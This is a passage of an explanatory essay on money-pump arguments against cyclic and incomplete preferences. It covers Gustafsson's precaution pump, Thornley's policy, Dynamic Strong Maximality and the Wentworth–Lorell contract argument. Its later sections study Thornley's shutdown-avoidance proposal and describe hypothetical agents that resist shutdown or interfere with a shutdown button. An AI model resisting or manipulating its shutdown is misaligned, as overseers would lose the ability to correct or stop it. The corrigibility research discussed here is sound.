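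Mongin's deeper worry is that preferences may depend on the event being gambled on. He imagines a rock climber choosing which of three mountains to climb next year. If the climber is in excellent shape, all three will be equally dull, and if in mediocre shape, equally horrendous. The intransitive preferences appear only if the climber is in fair shape. Gambles on the climber's fitness therefore produce only one strict preference, but a cycle needs three. Mongin argues that gambling on a coloured wheel instead doesn't help, because each colour still leaves the climber's fitness uncertain.

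That last step seems mistaken for his own example. If the climber thinks every combination of colour and fitness is possible, there are nine events to compare. In the event that combines fair shape with the right colour, each gamble in the cycle is strictly better than the next, and in the other eight the climber is indifferent, so the dominance principle gives the full cycle. The objection does hold for people who care about the wheel itself, such as someone superstitious about colours.

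### Which of these results need completeness

Gustafsson argues for the four requirements in the table, and only his arguments for the last two rely on completeness.

| Requirement | Preferences it forbids | Needs completeness? |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclicity | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and longer cycles | No |
| Strong acyclicity | A ≻ B ≿ C ≿ A, and longer cycles | No |
| Transitivity of strict preference | A ≻ B ≻ C without A ≻ C | Yes |
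| Full transitivity | A ≿ B ≿ C without A ≿ C | Yes |

Suppose a professor prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. These preferences violate transitivity but don't form a circle. Nothing would make the professor swap A for C at the end of the upfront series, so the argument doesn't apply. An argument against these preferences must first show that gaps are irrational. A cycle of weak preferences contains no gaps, so either the souring route or the eventwise route rules it out directly.

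Gustafsson has another pump, which needs neither contested premise, for a professor who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Before the final choice between A and C, the dean offers C plus $5. This is better than C and, given completeness, at least as good as A, so a cautious professor would take it. The professor prefers B to C plus $5, and A minus $15 to B, so they pay $15 at the start. The pump doesn't work against the coffee drinker, who has only one strict preference.

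### What limits the loss

In every version, each step can add no more to the price than the agent's margin at that point. If m₁ is the margin at the first step, m₂ the margin at the next one once both options already carry the price reached so far, and so on, then

total loss ≤ m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

If the margins stay constant, the amount the professor can lose grows without limit as the dean adds steps. If the margins halve after each round, the professor can lose at most $60 + $30 + $15 + … = $120, however many rounds there are.

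Often the cycle will disappear as the agent loses money. The professor prefers A to B because the higher rank is worth giving up $500 in pay. After losing a few thousand dollars, they may need the $500 more than the rank, and they will then rank the contracts by salary. If this happens after they have lost $2,000, the dean can't take much more. But if the professor's next salary restores both their savings and their old preferences, the dean can start again.

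An agent may be completely protected if it prefers one option to another by a small enough margin. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* argues that arbitrarily small payments may not exist. If the professor prefers A to B by less than a cent, the dean can't charge for swapping B for A. Gustafsson suggests charging a cent with some probability instead, but the post replies that there may also be a limit to how small a probability anyone can produce. If so, not every possible cycle is exploitable. This matters little for the size of the loss, because it only exempts agents from whom the dean could have taken almost nothing per step.

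The professor could also stop the payments by planning to keep A and sticking to that plan, though this may have drawbacks of its own. Otherwise, the amount the dean can take depends mostly on the margins and on how many offers he can make. With margins of $20, he could take almost $60 in a single round, but with margins of one cent, he would need at least 2,000 rounds to take $60.

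## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be forced to pay?

The professor with cyclic preferences pays the dean because the professor prefers accepting the offer to refusing it at every step. An agent with a preferential gap has no preference at some steps, so an exploiter needs another way to get it to pay. Gustafsson found one, but it works only on an agent that follows a particular rule of caution.

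*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson, 2016) discusses an example of a gap in which someone compares a career in law with one as a clarinettist and can't judge either to be at least as good as the other. Suppose a graduate in this position has an offer from a law firm (A), and a recruiter can replace it with an offer from an orchestra (B). The graduate has no preference between the two, and still has none if the pay for either job is cut by less than $1,000.

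Philosophers often use this kind of insensitivity to argue that gaps exist. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) study this argument and two variants in *Small amendment arguments*, and conclude that none of the three necessarily reveals a problem for rational choice. To prove the graduate's preferences faulty, a critic has to show that they lead to a bad result.

### A loss the graduate can avoid

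In what Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump, the recruiter first offers to swap A for B and, if the graduate accepts, then offers to swap B for A minus $1. A graduate who accepts both has paid $1 for a job they already had. But as with the apple and the orange, their preferences allow both swaps but don't require either, so the recruiter may earn nothing.

If the graduate does make both swaps, Gustafsson considers the first one the mistake. In the second swap they only gave up B, which they don't prefer to what they got for it. In the first they gave up A, which they do prefer to what they ended up with. He then argues that the first swap is a mistake even if the graduate goes on to stop at B. This gives a precaution principle, where X⁻ is a soured version of X:

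It is irrational to turn down X now for a later choice between X⁻ and Y unless you prefer Y to X⁻.

A graduate who follows this principle refuses the first swap and keeps A. Gustafsson also gives a more general version, which compares all the results an agent could reach without choosing irrationally later. An option is irrational if at least one of its results is worse than some result of the alternative, and no result of the alternative is worse than any result of that option.

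Precaution doesn't help in the Dual-Souring Money Pump. If the graduate swaps A for B, the recruiter offers A back for $1, and if they keep A, she offers B for $1. Whatever they do first, they may end up paying $1 for a job they could have had for free. But the recruiter can't count on a profit either, because she may only exchange one job for the other without being paid.

### Four offers that force a payment

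Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump uses the precaution principle against the agent. The graduate holds A and knows that the recruiter will make these offers and that accepting any of them ends the series.

| Offer | If the graduate accepts | If the graduate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 and hear no more offers | A minus $1 | The recruiter makes offer 2 |
| 2. Pay $2 and hear no more offers | A minus $2 | The recruiter makes offer 3 |
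| 3. Swap A for B, free | B | The recruiter makes offer 4 |
| 4. Swap A for B, for $1 | B minus $1 | A |

At offer 4, the graduate has no preference between A and B minus $1, so they might choose either.

At offer 3, the agent can have B for free. If they refuse, they might end up with B minus $1, which is worse than B, or with A, which they don't prefer to B. The precaution principle therefore requires them to take B.

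At offer 2, they are therefore choosing between A minus $2 and B. They have no preference, so again they might choose either.

The agent can have A minus $1 at offer 1. If they refuse, they might end up with A minus $2, which is worse, or with B, which they don't prefer to A minus $1. The precaution principle therefore requires them to pay the dollar, even though they could have kept A for nothing by refusing all four offers.

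A graduate who is indifferent between A and B would pay nothing when given the same offers. That graduate would refuse offer 4, because A is better than B minus $1, and so would end up with A or B for free after refusing the first two offers. Both are better than A minus $2 and A minus $1, so the graduate has no reason to pay.

The argument doesn't require the graduate to trust their own judgement after a mistake. Suppose refusing offer 1 could be rational. If refusing offer 2 could also be rational, the graduate would have to take B at offer 3, because the precaution principle rules out going on to offer 4. They might then end up with either A minus $2 or B, so the precaution principle counts against refusing offer 1. If refusing offer 2 would be irrational, they would pay $2 at offer 2, and paying $1 at offer 1 is better. Refusing offer 1 is therefore irrational in both cases.

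### The premises behind the precaution principle

Gustafsson's argument against gaps shares five premises with his argument against cycles, including decision-tree separability and the claim that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could keep for free. Of the five premises it adds, two concern the nature of gaps, and he combines the other three with separability to derive the precaution principle.

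One premise is that when an agent has a preferential gap between two options, at least one of them can be made slightly worse without closing the gap. Gustafsson treats this as true by definition, because a gap that closed whenever either option got even slightly worse would work like indifference.

The other premise, symmetry, is that if the gap survives a souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other. The pump requires symmetry because it uses soured versions of both jobs. Gustafsson argues that a gap reflects some perplexity about how the options compare, and that this perplexity shouldn't depend on which option is soured.

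Rejecting symmetry would give an agent little protection. Suppose the gap remains after any cut of less than $1,000 to the law job's pay, but the graduate prefers the law job if the orchestra pays even a dollar less. The recruiter could then use a law job that pays $500 less than A. Compared with that job, the orchestra's pay could fall by up to $500 without closing the gap, and the law job's pay could fall by almost $500 more. If only the difference in pay matters, any gap of more than trivial width contains a pair of options the recruiter can use.

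The derivation of the precaution principle starts from the premise that an agent who knows what is coming would be irrational to pass up X for a choice between X⁻ and Y and then take X⁻. This premise goes beyond the ban on paying for what one could keep, because it applies even if the agent doesn't already have X. Offer 3 depends on this difference, since the graduate doesn't have the orchestra job when they pass it up.

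The premise covers only two choices in a row, so it doesn't count against sensible agents who face an infinite series of trades. But a critic may still ask why ending up with B minus $1 shows a fault, since the graduate began with A and doesn't prefer A to B minus $1.

The next premise, rational decomposition, is that if a series of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. Gustafsson defends it by pointing out that nobody can choose a whole series at once, so a ban on the series couldn't guide anyone unless it ruled out at least one of the choices.

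After the first swap in the Single-Souring Money Pump, the graduate's options are B and A minus $1, and nothing about either option depends on how the graduate got there. Saying that they must now refuse A minus $1 therefore means rejecting separability. A critic might compare the swaps to two medicines that are each safe alone but harmful together. The cases differ because the first medicine is still in the person's body, which gives them a reason to refuse the second.

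In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that money-pump arguments depend on an assumption that is probably false. Gustafsson replied in a forum discussion that separability rules out Thornley's proposal about remembering refused options.

If separability holds, the second swap isn't irrational, so the first one must be. But this only covers a graduate who goes on to make the second swap. The last premise, future-choice independence, extends the conclusion to graduates who don't. Under this premise, whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. It can depend on what the agent expects to choose, so the premise is compatible with backward induction. Since the first swap is irrational if the second follows, it is also irrational if the second doesn't.

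This premise is plausible for most choices. If two people take the same gamble with the same information, one isn't less rational because the gamble turned out badly. But the gambler who loses need not have been irrational at all, and one could say the same of someone who makes both swaps. Suppose the graduate had good reason to expect to stop at B, and then took A minus $1 on a whim. Gustafsson's argument requires that making both swaps be irrational, however good that reason was. Someone who thinks the first swap was a reasonable risk and the second went against no preference can accept future-choice independence and still reject the precaution principle.

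### Paying to avoid one's own choices

Critics object most to the idea that the graduate should avoid a later choice just because they might choose badly, even though that choice will be entirely up to them. Suppose the graduate always keeps what they have when they lack a preference, and knows this. They know they would refuse to pay $2 at offer 2, so refusing offer 1 will cost them nothing, but the precaution principle still requires them to pay the dollar.

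The professor with cyclic preferences pays the dean $15 because they correctly predict that they would otherwise end up with B, which they like less than A minus $15. The graduate, by contrast, pays $1 to avoid a $2 payment that they know they would never make.

Gustafsson considers an objection about agents who are certain how they would resolve a later choice. He replies that he derives the precaution principle without assuming anything about what the agent expects, so its premises are no less plausible when the agent is certain. He thinks the objection is appealing because of a different idea, that it would be irrational for the graduate to break their habit later, but Separability rules out that idea too.

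This reply shows that the critic must reject a premise, but it doesn't make the payment more sensible. If the premises imply that someone should pay to prevent something they know won't happen, that is a reason to doubt the premises.

The precaution principle also applies however unlikely the bad choice is. Suppose the graduate has a one-in-a-million chance of accepting offer 4 and paying $1 for the orchestra job. Refusing offer 3 then almost certainly means keeping A. The graduate doesn't prefer B to A, yet the principle requires them to take B because of the tiny chance of ending up with B minus $1. If they were indifferent between the jobs, such a small risk could reasonably break the tie. But they have a gap, so even cutting one job's pay by several hundred dollars wouldn't make them prefer the other.

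Gustafsson's more general defence of precaution is that refusing could make the agent worse off but not better off, because no result of refusing is better than what the agent could have now. For the graduate, this is true only in the sense that they don't prefer any of those results. The law job and the orchestra each have advantages over the other, but the graduate can't say which matter more. A graduate who keeps the law job open for its advantages therefore has some reason to take the risk.

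It makes a difference here whether the graduate has no ranking of the jobs or an indeterminate one. On the second view, several complete rankings fit the graduate's attitudes, and there is no fact about which of them is theirs. Gustafsson argued in 2016 that the standard money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and can be indeterminate. In the Precaution Money Pump, one can work through the offers separately for each ranking the graduate might have:

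- If they prefer the law job, they refuse every offer and keep A.
- If they prefer the orchestra, they refuse the first two offers and take B for free.
- If they are indifferent, they end up with A or B for free.

No complete ranking of the two jobs leads to a payment. The payment comes from combining a gap with the precaution principle.

A graduate who treated each offer as the last would also refuse to pay $1, and then $2, for a job they already have. They might take B for free or pay $1 for it, but would never pay to keep A. So the recruiter can rely on getting a dollar only from a graduate who looks ahead and follows the precaution principle. That graduate would have been safe in the Single-Souring Money Pump.

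### Later work on completeness

Gustafsson later gave another argument in *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) cite both this paper and the 2022 book for the claim that incomplete preferences make an agent vulnerable to money pumps. They treat agents with complete preferences as immune to the set-ups in both works.

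Such agents can still be vulnerable in other ways. Elga and Gustafsson's own argument is about an agent with complete preferences that cares whether the evidence behind a bet is ambiguous. It might, for example, prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. They show that, under some further assumptions, this agent will sometimes prefer X to Y while knowing that it would rank Y at least as high as X whatever it learned about some question. If it holds a slightly worse version of X, it will pay a small charge to avoid hearing the answer, because it would swap what it holds for Y if it heard it. The agent could have kept the worse version of X without paying, by turning down every offer.

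That argument doesn't need the precaution principle. After hearing the answer, the agent would strictly prefer Y to the soured X, so it can predict its own choice. Like the professor, it pays because it expects to do something later that it doesn't want now. Elga and Gustafsson also need to assume only that the agent chooses rationally at points it can reach without a mistake.

*Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) analyses rational decision making with incomplete preferences and finds completeness neither compelling as a norm nor plausible as psychology. This objection concerns whether people should have complete preferences, and it doesn't settle whether Gustafsson's pump works.

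### How much one run can take

If the graduate does follow the precaution principle, the recruiter can charge much more than a dollar. The graduate must regard A minus the second charge as a possible choice over B, so the second charge has to be less than $1,000. The first charge only has to be lower than the second. The recruiter could ask for $998 at offer 1 and $999 at offer 2. If offer 3 is a free swap to B, the recruiter can never get $1,000.

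She can do better by also charging for the swaps she never expects to make. Suppose the offers are now as follows:

| Offer | If the graduate accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minus $1,799 |
| 2 | A minus $1,800 |
| 3 | B minus $899 |
| 4 | B minus $900 |

If the graduate refuses all four offers, they keep A for free. At offer 4, the orchestra job costs $900 more than the law job, so the preferential gap remains. At offer 3, precaution requires them to take B minus $899. At offer 2, the law job costs $901 more than the orchestra job, so the gap remains there too and they might pay $1,800. Precaution therefore requires them to pay $1,799 at offer 1.

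The limit in this version is the full width of the gap, counted in both directions. If the gap survives any charge below w_A on the law job and any charge below w_B on the orchestra job, then

loss in one run < w_A + w_B.

For the graduate, this is $2,000. If a gap closes as soon as either option costs 50 cents more, an agent can lose at most just under a dollar in a run. This assumes that only the difference between the two charges matters, so that the gap is equally wide when both jobs cost several hundred dollars.

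Gustafsson also describes a ruinous version, in which the agent pays a large sum at the start to avoid a long series of these pumps with gradually smaller payments. In the graduate's case, the recruiter could make four more offers before the four above, with every charge $1,799 higher than in the originals. If the graduate refused all four new offers, they would reach the old ones and pay $1,799. By the same reasoning as before, they would pay $3,598 at the start. With six such sets, or 24 offers in all, they would pay $10,794 for a job they already had.

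The recruiter can get this much only if the graduate would still have the same gap when either job left them about $10,000 poorer. If the gap would close after a loss of $3,000, she can't keep adding sets of offers, and the total loss stays within a few thousand dollars.

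## Which choice rules protect incomplete preferences, and do the rules complete them?

A graduate who ignores the precaution principle can lose a dollar only by making swaps that their preferences allow but don't require, so they are free to adopt a rule for the choices their preferences leave open.

Two series of offers show how the proposed rules differ. Both begin with an offer to swap the law job (A) for the orchestra (B) at no charge. The recruiter then offers to swap B for A minus $1 in the souring series, or for A plus $500 in the sweetening series. The graduate knows which series is coming, and the gap is wide enough that they have no preference between B and any of these versions of the law job.

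| Rule | Possible results of the souring series | Possible results of the sweetening series |
|---|---|---|
| Trade only for something strictly preferred | A | A |
| Never choose something worse than an option already refused | A or B | A, B or A plus $500 |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality (explained below) | A or B | B or A plus $500 |

Every rule in the table prevents the loss of a dollar. Only Dynamic Strong Maximality also ensures that the graduate doesn't end up with A when they could have had A plus $500.

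### Trading only for something better

The status-quo rule, which is to trade only for something strictly preferred, comes from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) recall the original example in *Why Not Subagents?*, where an agent keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom. Such an agent behaves like a committee in which each member has a veto, and accepts a trade only if every member gains.

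An agent can follow the rule without foresight or memory. If its strict preferences are transitive, every swap leaves it with something better than anything it held before. It also can't end up with something worse than an offer it refused, because it refused only offers that were no better than what it held at the time, and every later swap was an improvement.

An agent who follows the rule can miss small gains, but foresight prevents them from missing large ones. If the second offer in the sweetening series were A plus $5,000, the graduate would prefer it to B and expect to take it, so they would accept the first swap. With A plus $500, they expect to refuse the second swap and keep B, which they don't prefer to A. They therefore keep A and miss the extra $500.

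The graduate can miss out on much more in a longer series. Suppose the recruiter offers ten swaps, alternating between the orchestra and the law firm, and each job pays $900 more than the one before. Refusing any swap ends the series. The graduate would refuse the tenth swap, because $900 doesn't close the gap. Knowing this, they would refuse the ninth, and so on back to the first. They keep A, although accepting all ten swaps would have given them A plus $9,000. This assumes that the gap stays the same size as the pay rises. Nobody else gains the $9,000, but by their own ranking the graduate is worse off than they could have been.

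### Remembering what one has refused

Under Thornley's policy, an agent never chooses an option they like less than one they have already turned down. A graduate who has given up A for B can't then take A minus $1, so they keep B. The policy also keeps them from losing money in the precaution pump, because someone who has refused B at no charge won't later pay a dollar for it.

Thornley proves that the policy never requires the agent to choose against a strict preference, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it uses backward induction.

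1. An agent with foresight goes on only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X.
2. Suppose X ≻ Y. After refusing X, the agent can't choose Y under the policy, so it must choose Z.
3. This goes against a preference only if Y ≻ Z.
4. But then X ≻ Y ≻ Z, so X ≻ Z by transitivity. Both Y and Z are worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

The same idea works for longer series of choices. If there are finitely many possible results, there is at least one, M, such that the agent prefers no other result to M. An agent that heads for M never passes up anything it prefers to M, so neither its preferences nor the policy will ever give it a reason to stop heading for M.

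The policy requires both transitive preferences and foresight. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z. Once it refuses X, the policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must choose Z even though it prefers Y. An agent without foresight may refuse X and be left with only worse options, and then it can't follow the policy.

The policy depends only on past offers, so it allows the graduate to keep A in the sweetening series. When they refuse the first swap, nobody has yet offered them A plus $500. Thornley later proposed a stronger rule, Caprice, that also takes future offers into account. It treats a gap as a disagreement between several utility functions. For the graduate, one function might value the law job at $1,000 more than the orchestra, and another at $1,000 less. Caprice excludes a series of trades if another available series leads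 to a result that every function ranks at least as high and at least one ranks higher. The agent chooses arbitrarily among the rest. In the sweetening series, both functions rank A plus $500 above A, so the graduate must accept the first swap.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives the most general results, using a rule that doesn't require transitive preferences. This rule builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* for agents whose preferences are strongly acyclic (no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one).

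Under ordinary maximality, an agent may choose any option unless it prefers another available option. Under Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another, then eliminates anything it considers exactly as good as an eliminated option, and repeats this until nothing changes. Suppose the graduate prefers A to A minus $1, is indifferent between A minus $1 and a teaching job, and has a gap between the teaching job and A. Maximality allows them to choose the teaching job, but Strong Maximality doesn't, because they consider the job exactly as good as A minus $1, which they have eliminated. Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are strongly acyclic.

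Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) applies this to plans. An agent may follow a plan from a given node if

- the plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available there, and
- the agent did not earlier have a more choiceworthy plan.

The second condition only breaks ties, so it never makes the agent choose against a preference. After the graduate swaps A for B, the first condition may allow both B and A minus $1. The second excludes A minus $1, because the graduate could have kept A.

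Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain when its preferences merely allow it to. Without chance events, strongly acyclic preferences are enough to make an agent unexploitable, even if it is myopic and uses plain Strong Maximality. To be opportunistic, an agent must look ahead, and the assumptions required depend on how it does so.

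| Type of chooser using DSM | Without chance events | With chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Follows only plans that were acceptable at the start | The same, if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Sophisticated | The same | The same for feasible plans, even if probabilities depend on later plans |
| Resolute | The same, by definition | The same, by definition |

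The results for chance events further assume that the agent values a plan by the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, and that its ranking of plans does not change as it moves through the tree. Petersen also gives the agent a single set of probabilities, so all the incompleteness is in its utilities.

The condition on probabilities fails when, for example, someone fills a box with money only if they predict that the agent will later leave a second box alone. Whether the box is full then depends partly on the agent's later plans. Naive choice has trouble with such cases even when preferences are complete.

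Sophisticated choosers need DSM for another reason. Backward induction compares the options at one node at a time, and with gaps this can fail to rule out enough options. The graduate may choose either B or A minus $1 when those are the only options, but adding A rules out A minus $1 and not B. Rabinowicz suggested handling ties by solving the whole problem separately for each tied option and comparing the solutions. Petersen proves that this method isn't always enough when combined with Strong Maximality, but is when combined with DSM.

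### Does a refused option still matter?

Gustafsson objects that Thornley's policy conflicts with decision-tree separability. Under that principle, the refused job, like a sunk cost, shouldn't affect the choice between B and A minus $1.

The forum question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* takes separability to mean that agents have no memory. Gustafsson denies that his argument depends on the agent having a bad memory. The graduate may remember A perfectly, but that memory gives them no reason to prefer B to A minus $1.

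He also points out that Thornley's policy is not new. His book discusses it as the conservative approach to resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to its plan only when it doesn't prefer to do something else. A professor with cyclic preferences who plans to keep B must turn down A minus $15 even though they prefer it. The graduate never has to act against a preference in this way, so the conservative approach is easier to defend than plan-keeping in general.

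It is also unclear how much of the policy is ruled out by separability. If A minus $1 and B are both rational choices at the second node, the graduate may pick between them however they like, whether by tossing a coin, choosing the job nearer home, or making a habit of never taking something worse than what they gave up. A graduate with this habit can agree that taking A minus $1 would be rational and still never take it. Gustafsson would say that they were irrational to give up A, since his precaution principle applies whatever their habits are. But they don't lose a dollar, so the remaining dispute is about whether they were rational, not whether they can be exploited.

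Thornley similarly argues that someone designing an artificial agent needs a rule that the agent can follow, that works, and that doesn't conflict with its preferences. Whether philosophers would call the agent rational matters much less. Gustafsson replies that he doesn't see why separability should be less plausible for artificial agents, and that an agent can also avoid these losses by having complete preferences. He is right that safety from money pumps is no reason to choose incomplete preferences over complete ones. A designer would need some other reason to want incomplete preferences, but an agent that follows these rules can keep them without losing anything in these cases.

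### A contract that completes the preferences

Wentworth later came to think the status-quo rule was a mistake. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by its own standards if it commits to more complete ones. In their example, John and David share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both like cheese least and sausage most, but they disagree about the toppings in between.

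| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. It then gets one offer, anchovy if it has mushroom or pepperoni if it has anchovy. It has four possible plans.

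| If they have mushroom | If they have anchovy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse anchovy | Refuse pepperoni | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept anchovy | Accept pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept anchovy | Refuse pepperoni | 3 | 1 |
| Refuse anchovy | Accept pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With both vetoes in place, they refuse every offer. If they sign a contract giving up both vetoes, each gains half a unit. They still have a one-half chance of ending up with anchovy, but otherwise they now get pepperoni instead of mushroom. They also act as if they ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

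If they start with anchovy three quarters of the time, this contract lowers David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25, because he gives up anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, the chance of anchovy stays at three quarters and pepperoni replaces mushroom in the remaining quarter. David's expected utility rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

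They claim that such a contract exists whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of the two and some third option. If no such trio exists, the agent's choices already fit a utility function if any remaining gaps are treated as indifference. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because the agent has an incentive to keep completing them until it maximizes utility.

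Wentworth and Lorell present this as an informal argument and list several problems with it. One is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but judge each trade as if it were the last. Wentworth and Lorell think this combination is still realistic if a designer, evolution or a training process sets an agent's preferences in advance. The argument also assumes that John and David agree on how likely each offer is. If they don't, there may be no contract that both want, although they might be able to bet on the difference.

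An agent that looks ahead throughout gains nothing from the contract. If David's and John's utilities are two utility functions belonging to a single agent, both functions rank accepting every offer above refusing every offer, so DSM excludes refusing every offer from the start. It permits the other three plans, none of which is better than another on both functions. The contract argument therefore works against agents that follow the status-quo rule, but it doesn't show that every agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to close them.

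### Permitted choices and actual choices

Another worry is that the protective rules themselves complete the preferences. Someone who has given up A for B, and then always refuses to trade B for A minus $1, seems to have come to prefer B. Critics of Thornley's policy ask how a change in the way one chooses differs from a change in what one prefers.

Within a single run, an agent that follows DSM may act just like one with complete preferences. Each of the three pizza plans that DSM permits matches a complete ranking of the toppings. Accepting anchovy and refusing pepperoni, for example, fits an agent that likes anchovy best. The dominated plan, refusing every offer, is the only one that fits no complete ranking. The agent would have to rank mushroom above anchovy and anchovy above pepperoni, although it prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

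Comparing separate runs shows the difference. Suppose many identical graduates choose between the law job and the orchestra job, and many others choose between the same jobs with the orchestra paying $500 more. Some in each group may choose the law job and others the orchestra. A complete ranking can't produce this pattern, because graduates who were indifferent between the original jobs would all take the orchestra job once it paid $500 more.

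Petersen uses a similar distinction to answer the worry, which *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls trammelling. What an agent may choose is different from what it must choose and from what it does choose. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule stands between a bale of hay and a bucket of water, which it can't compare. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but it could just as well have gone to the water, and it may do so next time. In the same way, DSM limits the final results an agent can reach, but every result that was acceptable at the start was open to it. Petersen offers this as a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

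In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that this only moves the completion to the start, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, the agent acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Knowing that it might have picked another plan doesn't help someone predict what it will do once it is running.

Both are right about different things. Predicting how an agent will choose in a fresh problem requires knowing the gaps in its preferences, since one run reveals little about the next. But people affected by a single long run, such as one that lasts for an AI system's whole period of use, should be more concerned about the plan the agent is following.

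### Options the agent did not foresee

The distinction between permitted and actual choices works less well if the agent wasn't aware of some of its later options. Suppose the graduate thinks the choice between A and B is final and takes B. The recruiter then unexpectedly offers A minus $1. The graduate had no plan involving this offer when they chose B, so one can't say they were free to choose A minus $1 at the start. Yet if they refuse anything worse than what they gave up, they will reliably keep B, despite the gap between B and A minus $1. Petersen accepts that this is a form of trammelling.

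This completion can't happen if the new offers only give the agent new ways to reach results it already knew about. If the offers include new results, Petersen proves a limit on how far the completion can go. Petersen sorts all possible results into classes, so that the agent can compare any two results in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent's choice among the best results of the different classes remains open, however many unexpected offers it has faced.

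If two classes each contain a hundred differently ranked results, this limit guarantees an open choice between only two of the 200. Among lower-ranked results, the agent's past choices can settle what it picks. A graduate who has turned down a law job at one salary will always refuse the same job for less pay, and more of their choices become fixed as they refuse more offers.

The limit also doesn't cover ordinary gaps like the graduate's. The graduate can compare A with A minus $2,000, and A minus $2,000 with B, but not A with B, so the jobs can't be sorted into separate classes. The proof applies only if no improvement, however large, would let the agent compare results from different classes. That assumption is extreme for most human choices, but it is what Thornley proposes for artificial agents.

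### Why Thornley wants agents with gaps

Thornley's proposal is meant to keep an AI agent from resisting shutdown. An agent with complete preferences will usually care when it is shut down. Even if it is indifferent between a short and a long period of operation, it gains a reason to stay on if the long one becomes slightly more productive, or to cause its own shutdown if the short one does. Thornley therefore proposes that agents have preferences between periods of the same length, but never between periods of different lengths. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to choose this way.

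If the agent's choices gradually closed these gaps in its preferences, it could come to prefer a later shutdown and spend resources on delaying it. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell see their argument as a threat to the proposal, and Petersen set out to show that an agent can keep its gaps without ending up worse off.

But gaps and DSM alone are not enough. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants to make paperclips can either allow a shutdown or resist it.

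| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips |

An agent that only maximizes paperclips resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing. An agent with preference gaps between the two lengths has many utility functions, which differ in the value they assign to a late shutdown relative to an early one. Resisting is better on a function that counts only paperclips. On a function that deducts two paperclips for a late shutdown, allowing scores 1 and resisting scores 0. Since neither option is better on every function, DSM permits both, and the agent might resist.

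Thornley therefore adds the condition that an agent with no preference between several outcomes should prefer not to give anything up to change their probabilities. Someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream they get from a prize wheel won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. By resisting shutdown, the agent would lose one paperclip whether the shutdown came early or late, and would only change the chance of each, so under this condition it allows the shutdown.

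Petersen agrees that DSM alone doesn't make an agent accept shutdown, and has not worked out how the rule works with Thornley's other conditions. Those conditions give the agent a strict preference for allowing shutdown, even though some of its utility functions rank resisting higher. The proofs about chance events rank plans by those functions, so they don't automatically apply to such an agent.

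In the sweetening series, the feature of DSM that prevents missed gains can also give an agent a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose nobody presses the button in result A, and somebody does in result B. If pressing the button for a while would let the agent reach an improved version of A, DSM forbids it to stay with plain A. The agent must take the path through the button, whether or not it continues to the improved result. An agent following the status-quo rule would have left the button alone.

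Finally, an agent may not try to keep its preference gaps even if it loses nothing through them. Suppose someone offers to make the graduate prefer law to music. The graduate would then always choose A over B, which by their present preferences is no worse than choosing B. They have no reason to pay for the change and no clear reason to refuse it. Thornley considers this a serious limitation of the proposal and suggests training agents to value keeping their preferences as they are.

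## Should an agent with imprecise beliefs choose by maximality or by E-admissibility?

The graduate can't rank the law job against the orchestra because they can't settle how much each job is worth to them. An agent may also fail to rank two options because it doesn't know how likely each is to pay off. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This evidence doesn't seem to fix a single probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Many philosophers would therefore give a range, such as 10% to 80%.

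### Sets of probabilities and utilities

The same model covers both kinds of gap. It describes the agent by a set of pairs (p, u), each made up of a probability function and a utility function. The agent weakly prefers X to Y if and only if

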